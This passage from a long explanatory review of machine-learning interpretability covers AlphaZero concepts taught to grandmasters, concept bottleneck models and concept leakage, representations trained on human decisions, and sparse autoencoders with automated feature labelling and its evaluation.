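v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

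where z⁺(t) stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻(t) for those along a weaker one. The direction then represents something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Most candidate concepts were of no use for teaching. The researchers tested each one on an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student on some examples of the concept, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept only directions that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Passing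 this last filter suggests that a concept is unusual in human play, though it can't prove that no player has ever thought of it.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

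| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the protection of Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for less valuable pieces and still gain an advantage. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual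 pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept, but concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. People may be able to learn such a concept without being able to describe it, and teaching with puzzles avoided the need for new words.

### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

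The experiment had no comparison group. The researchers checked whether random positions from AlphaZero's games would teach a student network as much, but they did not do this with people. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising, and so begun to look for less obvious moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for such moves routinely. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few per concept.

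A fairer test would use many more than four players. It would give one group AlphaZero's solutions to positions that illustrate a single concept and the other group its solutions to unrelated positions, then test both groups on the same new puzzles. The results make it plausible that a person can learn from a machine's internal representations, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

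### From grandmasters to other people

Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's concepts. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond what they can do alone. A grandmaster knows what the normal move would be, so a few examples can show what is unusual about AlphaZero's choice. A beginner might find almost any strong move equally mysterious. The four champions' success is therefore weak evidence that club players could learn the same concepts from the same puzzles.

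The grandmasters needed deep knowledge of chess but not of neural networks. An experienced pathologist might similarly be able to learn a new category of tissue from a network's examples. Medicine would be harder than chess, though, because a pathologist can't check a diagnosis the way a chess player can check a move, by playing out the position.

Less experienced people may need explanations that connect the machine's advice to a goal they already understand. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports an experiment by Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues, in which people played a cook in a busy kitchen and received advice from a machine. Some of the advice was deliberately unreliable. It still helped when it came with a purpose the players already understood, as in "chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce", but lost more of its value when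 it only told them to chop tomatoes.

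## Building systems that reason through named concepts

Engineers can train a machine to use concepts that people already have, so that people don't need to learn the machine's concepts the way the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Earlier programs also worked this way, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into this kind of model.

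### One prediction, step by step

The model has the form ŷ = f(g(x)). The first part, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, into a short list of concept values. The second part, f, turns that list into the answer ŷ, such as whether the patient has severe arthritis. Suppose g gives each of three concepts a value between 0 and 1, and f multiplies each value by a weight:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
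| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow joint space | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to 2.25. If f subtracts a constant of 1.8 and outputs "severe" whenever the result is above zero, the result here is 0.45 and the output is "severe". The last column explains this output. The bone spur supplies 60% of the total, and calcification contributes very little.

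A radiologist who looks at the X-ray may see that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. If she sets the spur's value to 0, the sum computed by f falls to −0.9 and the answer changes to "not severe". She also learns that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the spur.

Her correction changes a number in the model, but it doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur. The explanation also starts at the concept values, so how g computed 0.9 from the pixels remains as obscure as in any other network.

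### Training and simulated corrections

Every training example needs the right answer and a label for each concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In the first, f learns from the human concept labels, separately from g. In the second, f learns from the values that g produces. In the third, the two parts train together to minimise

Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

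where L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

On knee X-rays, a bottleneck of ten concepts did not make predictions less accurate. The typical error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was about 0.42 when the model's parts were trained together, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, a bottleneck of 112 concepts, such as wing colour, lowered accuracy from the ordinary network's 82.5% to 80% when the parts were trained together and 76% when they were trained separately.

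The researchers simulated a user's corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model with a very small λ, corrections made the answers slightly worse. Its concept values had come to differ from the human labels during training, so f did not work as well with the correct values.

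### Corrections by people

Unlike real people, simulated users never make mistakes or get bored. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people: 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers used only six concepts per task to avoid overloading people. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

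| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Concepts helped compared with no support, but they did not reliably improve overall accuracy in either task compared with the model's answer alone. They did help with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts were right about 68% of these, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

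About a third of those who could change concepts never did. People changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the correct ones, leaving two-thirds of the errors in place. Without the people who never changed anything, accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, reliably better than with the answer alone. This may be because the people who made changes were more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since leaving out those who made no changes made no difference for emails. They suggest that corrections work best when the task is hard but the concepts are easy to see, as with a striped chest, whereas whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion.

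### Concept leakage

Corrections also depend on a value labelled "bone spur" containing information about bone spurs and nothing else. Marconato and colleagues show how this can fail with dSprites, the collection of white shapes on a black background. Engineers train features for shape and size, using human labels for both, on pictures where the shape is always in the centre. They then freeze the features and train a classifier on them to tell whether a shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size don't indicate position, so the classifier should do no better than chance, but it does. The size feature might give 0.52 for a medium square at the top right and 0.48 for the same square at the bottom left. The classifier can use that difference, even though a person would read both values as "medium".

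Marconato and colleagues define leakage, Λ, as excess predictive accuracy. They take the best predictor of the label Y that uses the named features M, and subtract the score of the best predictor that ignores them:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | features)] − max E[log r(Y)]

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label. Suppose the two corners are equally common and a predictor can use the features to guess correctly 80% of the time for either corner. With logarithms to base 2, the score is −0.72 with the features and −1 without them. The leakage is the difference, 0.28 bits.

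If P is the position, their Proposition 2 states that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(P; Y)

where I is the information that one variable gives about another. Leakage is at least the information that the features carry about the label, because the best predictor can use all of it. It is at most the information that position carries, because the picture reveals the label only through position. In this example position settles the label completely, so the upper limit is 1 bit.

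If the features contain no information about position, leakage is zero, but zero leakage doesn't prove that they contain none. A feature could encode where a shape lies along the other diagonal, from top left to bottom right, which doesn't help tell these two corners apart. A test with one label can therefore miss leakage that would matter for another label.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

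The bird photographs Koh and colleagues used, a collection called CUB, are still the standard test for these models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the human concept labels for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. A concept bottleneck model trained with the same labels reached 58%, and one trained with Koh and colleagues' simplified labels reached 73%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and a network can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

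The simplified labels are part of the problem. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. These labels disagree with the ones for individual photographs in about 18% of cases, often because the relevant part of the bird isn't visible. A network can score perfectly on them by recognising the species and then predicting its typical features. In that case, the network infers the curved beak from the species, although the explanation presents the species as inferred from the beak.

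Some concept values depend little on what they name. Saralajew and colleagues tested the concept embedding model, a popular variant that attaches a list of extra numbers to each concept. When they blurred the bird's body part that a concept refers to, the concept's value fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A birdwatcher who checked the concept values would have had almost no clue why the prediction changed.

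Rounding the values to yes or no did little to stop leakage, even though it removes differences like that between 0.52 and 0.48. With the simplified labels, it barely reduced how well an ordinary bottleneck model's concept values predicted the species (from 69.0% to 68.5%). Computing each concept from a small patch of the picture had a larger effect, lowering the figure from 72% to 43% in a related design. Even then, concepts for wings and tails often depended on the head, which is a good guide to the species.

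Some researchers defend leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the extra information makes the answers more accurate. That is reasonable if a user only wants to identify the bird, but leakage causes problems when a user corrects "curved beak", because f has learned to treat that value as evidence of the species as a whole.

Models can avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and retrain the model. If the model's answers depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage on two collections of everyday pictures.

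### The price of a fixed vocabulary

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work. Labelling each of the 11,788 photographs in the bird collection for 312 attributes takes nearly 3.7 million judgements. Radiologists provided the labels for the knee X-rays.

A fixed list of concepts also leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. No one could have listed the AlphaZero concept that the grandmasters' teachers struggled to describe. If joint fluid matters but isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck model has to ignore it. Engineers can add a side channel that passes other information straight to the answer, but then the radiologist can't rely on her correction, because the side channel may still carry evidence of the spur she deleted.

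Newer methods have AI models list and label the concepts. One approach is to ask a language model what each class looks like and use its replies as concepts. Another starts from the features of a trained network. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) split a network's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activated each feature and ten that did not, and asked it to name the difference. GPT-4.1 then labelled up to 1,000 pictures per concept, and the researchers trained a bottleneck model on these labels. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

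They compared accuracy under a limit that keeps explanations short. On average, five concepts had to account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. In the knee example, two concepts are enough. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pictures | No bottleneck | Concepts from a language model | Concepts from the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 76.7 | 58.1 | 73.7 |
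| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

The remaining loss of three to seven percentage points may be acceptable for classifying birds, but is harder to accept for skin cancer. Without such a tight limit, the loss can almost disappear. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 tasks, against 87.38% for a simple classifier with full access to the same representation. They chose concepts whose text codes, added in the right proportions, best reconstructed each picture's representation. A good reconstruction preserves accuracy whether or not each name fits, so the small loss is weak evidence that the names are right.

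### When the names are wrong

Language models sometimes propose concepts that no picture can show, such as "spicy" or "loud". For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Systems can also assign a sensible concept to the wrong pictures. Many rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. De Santis, Bich and colleagues, who developed LCBM, found that CLIP often misjudges which concepts are present.

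Names for a network's own features can be wrong too. GPT-4.1 gave some skin-lesion features names related to skin tone, probably because the researchers' highlighting had coloured the skin around the mole. De Santis, Tong and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they train new concept detectors instead of using the original features. The detectors' outputs matched GPT-4.1's labels well on new pictures. But GPT-4.1 also supplied the training labels, so this match shows only that the labels are consistent enough to learn.

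High accuracy does not show that the names are correct either. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly in a test with 100 ImageNet classes.

In many recent models, the part that computes the concept values (g) and the part that computes the answer from them (f) only multiply and add. If r is the network's representation of a picture, the concept values are W_c r and the answer is W_f W_c r, where W_c and W_f are tables of weights. The two tables multiply into a single table W, so the answer is W r. With enough concepts, f can undo whatever mixture g has made, much as a later layer can recover size from the rotated code for the squares. The concepts' names then don't affect the answer. Tapli and colleagues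 add a non-linear step inside g, which keeps the tables from merging and makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. This step doesn't guarantee that each value matches its name.

Short explanations limit the problem but don't remove it. In De Santis, Tong and colleagues' bird test, real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts accounted for nearly all of an answer, but this advantage largely disappeared with ten or more.

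### Training on people's decisions

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, drop names altogether and judge a representation by how well people decide when they see it. A network φ turns each case x into a few numbers, and a program displays these as a plot or a face. The aim is to choose the network's weights θ so as to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(φ_θ(xᵢ)))

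where h is the person's decision, yᵢ is the right one, and ℓ is the cost of a mistake.

Adjusting the weights requires knowing how a small change in the display would change the decision, and nobody can calculate that for a person. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate people. They show people the current displays, record their decisions, fit the imitator to those decisions, and adjust φ until the imitator decides better. Then they show the new displays to real people, because the imitator may be wrong about how people will respond to them.

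In the first experiment, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction. Twelve computer science students looked at flat plots of the clouds and identified the letter in each. Their accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, as the system learned to turn the clouds so that the shape was visible. Practice may explain some of the gain, although nobody told the students whether they were right. A computer could classify the clouds perfectly from some plots that meant nothing to a person, so training for machine accuracy alone would not have produced the view that people could read.

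In the second experiment, crowd workers predicted which real loans borrowers had repaid. Alongside the data, they saw a face that represented a computer assistant and changed its expression from loan to loan. Once trained on people's decisions, the faces raised accuracy from 57.5% to 69%. Showing people a plain numerical prediction worked about as well, and the machine alone reached 73%. When the researchers swapped faces between loans with the same predicted decision, accuracy fell, so the faces conveyed more than "approve" or "refuse". Of the people who saw the faces, 83% said they had used the data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the numerical prediction.

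A third experiment, with simulated doctors, shows why the best advice depends on what its reader already knows. A patient's risk was the sum of diabetes (0 or 1), heart disease (0 or 1) and delay before reaching hospital (0 to 3), and a total above 3 counted as high. Only the doctor knew the delay, but race and income were correlated with it, so an ordinary model used them as a substitute. If a patient has both diseases and a delay of 1, the true risk is 3. The model adds 1 for race and income and gets the right total, but a doctor who then adds the delay counts it twice, gets 4 and wrongly classes the patient as high-risk. When doctors always added the delay, 67% of their decisions were correct with the ordinary model and 100% with a model trained to account for their behaviour. Real doctors would be less predictable than these simulated ones, which followed formulas.

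People can make good decisions without understanding the reasons for the advice they receive. In the loan faces, sadness was linked to the interest rate and happiness to the length of the loan, but income affected more than half of the facial dimensions, so there was no simple way to read them. If a lender had refused CK because of a sad face, she would have had nothing to dispute. The same training loop could steer people towards decisions that suit the lender, since the designer chooses what it optimises. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge this danger and call for scrutiny of systems that learn how to influence people's decisions.

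## Finding features inside a trained model and labelling them

Most models in everyday use, including chatbots, have no concept bottleneck. To find out which concepts such a model already represents, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. This produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of unnamed features, and a person or a language model must then work out what each one stands for.

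### Rewriting activations as a few features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find concepts by looking at single neurons. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. If so, an activation x, which is a list of n numbers, is a sum of m directions, each multiplied by some amount, where m is much larger than n and most of the amounts are zero on any one input.

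A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns x into a list z of m amounts, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

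‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. The TopK variant has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activation at each token is a list of 2,304 numbers. They let between 80 and 320 features be active at once.

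Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both options rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training pushes toward using the single feature.

Researchers expect sparse features to be nameable because a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but each sentence contains only a few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). A code limited to a few features per sentence should therefore do best if each feature stands for one concept. Early dictionaries for a small language model did contain features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

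Sparsity provides the inductive bias that a method without labels needs under the impossibility theorem, but it doesn't suit all data. Every square in the earlier example has a size and a brightness, and the average sparsity penalty is the same for these two features as for the rotated pair. Sparsity can also distort a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a known case in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion", because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

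### One feature, from pictures to a score

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled the features of vision models. One example is feature 4762, from a dictionary of 12,288 features that they trained on DINOv2's activations for bird photographs.

Researchers found the ten photographs that activated the feature most strongly and divided each into 16 squares. They used a captioning model to describe each square. They then gave Gemma 4, a language model, the captions for five of the photographs and the feature's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. The activation was 5 for a square showing grass, 6 for a curled leaf and 3 for a bird's wing. Gemma's output described the feature as one that "primarily responds to green vegetation", especially the textures and shapes of leaves, grass and plants.

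To score this label, the researchers gave it back to Gemma with captions for the other five photographs and five random ones, and asked it to predict the activation in all 160 squares. The score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, was 0.76. A perfect positive linear relationship would score 1, and a useless label would score about 0.

The label was good at predicting where the feature would be active but worse at predicting how strongly. For one square of grass, Gemma predicted 9 and the real value was 5. Consistent exaggeration like this doesn't lower the correlation. The label also doesn't cover one of the examples it came from, a square of blue sky and cloud with an activation of 6, higher than that of the grass.

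Most features scored lower. The researchers tried 27 combinations of vision model, type of autoencoder and picture collection, and their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one combination as a check, its average fell to about zero, so the scores depended on what the pictures showed.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar system for language models, one that can label a million features for about $200. The system shows a language model 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asks for a brief description. Testing a label by using it to predict the activation at every token takes a lot of compute, so the paper introduces tests that need less. These include detection, in which a language model reads the label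 and decides which passages activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it decides whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context in which they activate the feature can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection.

Paulo and Belrose used this system on dictionaries of about 32,000 features. The labels scored 0.72 on average, where guessing gives 0.5. A quarter of them scored below 0.62 and another quarter above 0.8.

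### What a good label can hide

The label depends on which examples the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples are often concise and specific but fail to cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly from strong and weak examples can make the label too broad to mean much. For example, a feature might be strongly active on tennis scores and weakly active on any two numbers joined by a hyphen. The label "tennis scores" would fit its strongest examples but miss most of its uses, while "numbers" would cover them all but be too broad to be informative.

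A broad label can still score well, because the usual tests compare activating passages with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues collected the label "terms related to measurements and quantities", which would fit separate features for prices, distances and cooking times about equally well. Random passages would rarely reveal the difference between those features. The tests on groups of photographs had the same weakness when the alternative picture was random. A harder test would use passages that activate similar features.

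An accurate description of what activates a feature may not explain what the feature does in the model. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates this feature has no simple description, and the feature's label scored only 0.6 on detection. The researchers propose describing such features by changing them and observing the effect on the model's output.

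In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look at a feature's weights instead of example texts. They calculate which tokens the feature's direction makes more likely, then check whether the top ten are similar in spelling and meaning and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed favours "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". About a quarter of features passed in two sizes of Gemma 2, though the share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. They also tested their predictions by removing features while the model ran. Removing a feature that had passed typically changed the model's score for that feature's main token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable features that had failed.

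Some of the features that fail may still affect which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of favoured tokens would not reveal. But an engineer can't tell from a label such as "legal language", drawn only from example texts, whether removing the feature would change the model's legal advice.

### People and a language model on the same two features

Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether people could do the labelling. They recruited 21 people to label two features each and analysed the answers of 16, leaving out those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Each person studied five bird photographs per feature, with activations of 0, 1 or 2 printed on the squares, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activations in ten more photographs. People took 25 minutes on average to complete both features.

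Most people identified the right concepts, which were branches and water. One wrote that the first feature might relate to the bird's habitat or its size. Predicting the activations was harder, and people disagreed a lot. The table shows the correlation between their predictions and the real activations.

| Feature | Gemma | People, average | People, standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
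| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Gemma did better than the people on both features, although it saw only captions and they saw the photographs. Gemma and the people tended to predict well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62 over 14 photographs (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true relation could be weak or very strong. Six other photographs did not activate the feature at all. Gemma recognised four of them as inactive, and seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them.

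The study supports using a language model as a rough substitute for people on clear features. It provides much less evidence about unclear ones, because both features tested had an obvious subject and the analysis left out the people who found the task most confusing. Gemma's high scores also don't mean that a person who reads its label will predict the feature well, since each person in the study worked from their own description.

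### Testing features against annotated concepts

Human labels for the pictures allow a test that needs no written description of the features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used the bird collection from the concept bottleneck studies and a collection of everyday scenes. For each concept, they looked for up to three features that were together active on the right pictures. They measured the match by

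F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the activating pictures that show the concept, and R is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate at least one of the features. If 40 pictures activate the features, 30 of those show striped bellies, and the collection has 60 striped bellies in all, then P is 0.75, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

Such a match can be a coincidence. If striped birds in the collection usually sit on branches, for example, a feature that responds to branches may be matched to "striped". The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or striped belly. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the "striped"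 features minus the average change in the "solid" features, so a dictionary that always responds correctly gets 1 − (−1) = 2.

The features matched the concepts much less closely than simple classifiers trained on the human labels did, so the dictionaries recovered only part of what the activations contain about these concepts. Larger dictionaries were not reliably better. On birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but their response to the edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that happens to fit the labels. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

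Two common scores for whether a feature responds to one kind of thing hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones on the bird pictures, and a third measure gave the untrained ones a higher score. The new tests did distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders. But they depend on the annotations, which are noisy for the bird collection, and a useful feature for something nobody annotated doesn't raise the score.

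### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on language models by preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, they kept the features' directions within about 37 degrees of their random starting values. This version scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also did about as well at detecting concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact in a model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

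The restricted version could still learn a lot, so these results are less damning than they look. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction that can turn by up to 37 degrees can move some way towards almost any target. More importantly, a label describes what activates a feature, and this is determined by the encoder, which was free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random, only about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7. A good label score is therefore some evidence of learning, but little evidence about whether the model uses the feature's direction.

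In a second experiment, the researchers built artificial activations by combining 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the other three found almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

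### Different dictionaries from the same model

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights and matched the features of one to those of the other. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction closely resembled those of its match. For Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, only 30% were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no match in any of eight others.

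Some of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but the other dictionary had no similar feature. Someone who reads only one dictionary will therefore miss concepts that a second would have shown. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Failing to find a feature for deception, for example, would not show that a model never represents it.

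How much the features vary between runs depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty shared more features between runs than TopK autoencoders did. Longer training increased this overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. In earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, more than 90% of features appeared in both runs.

Two features can also point the same way without doing the same job, because they may be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when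 Li shuffled the partners. The lowest share came from the least sparse dictionaries, in which about 550 of 6,144 features were active per image patch. A feature's name from one run may not fit its partner in another, though Li had too few named features to test this directly.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more hopeful interpretation. They assume that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to a size of 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of features, compared with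 at most 15% for principal component analysis.

This fits much of the other evidence. The artificial experiment recovered mainly common directions, and the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run included the most rarely active ones. A common feature that several dictionaries share is probably more trustworthy than a rare one from a single run. But two dictionaries could agree because they share a bias, so agreement doesn't prove that a feature is basic to the model or that its label is right.

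### Concepts nobody thought to ask about

Sparse autoencoders have done badly at tasks where people already know which concept they want. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. The first used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used the autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. In the second, instructing a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the matching feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

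Peng and colleagues argue that the method is better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline can test each feature in a dictionary for a link with clicks, then read the labels of the most strongly linked features, which might include "surprise". Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher didn't know in advance that it was linked to clicks. A classifier for a known concept can't produce such a list, and neither can a concept bottleneck model whose makers must choose the concepts first.

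This defence explains most of the results, and instability does less harm when researchers use features to generate ideas. A dictionary that lacks some features yields fewer ideas, and a misleading label yields a bad idea that researchers can catch by testing it on new data. For example, they can have people mark which headlines are surprising and check whether those headlines get more clicks, which doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Explaining why a model made a particular decision is harder, because the label must be right and the model must have used the feature.

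### What trained users needed

Someone still has to find the useful features among thousands. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool for this. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology, and its dictionary has 6,144 features. A user can, for instance, rank the features by how often the articles that activate them are science or technology articles that the model classified as business. The tool shows snippets of text that activate each feature and lets the user type in new text to test a guess about what the feature represents.

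Five PhD students tried it in two-hour video calls. All did research related to explaining machine learning and already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each session still began with a review of the method, a tutorial, and practice questions on another model. The students then had 30 minutes to explore the news model.

The students liked the tool and found the rankings helpful, but often lacked the context to interpret a feature. The snippets showed only a few words around the most active token, while words elsewhere in the article could affect the activation, so a student who copied a snippet into the test box might get a different result. When a feature was linked to many errors, the snippet sometimes didn't contain enough to tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong topic label. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would be "limited by the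 quality of the SAEs".

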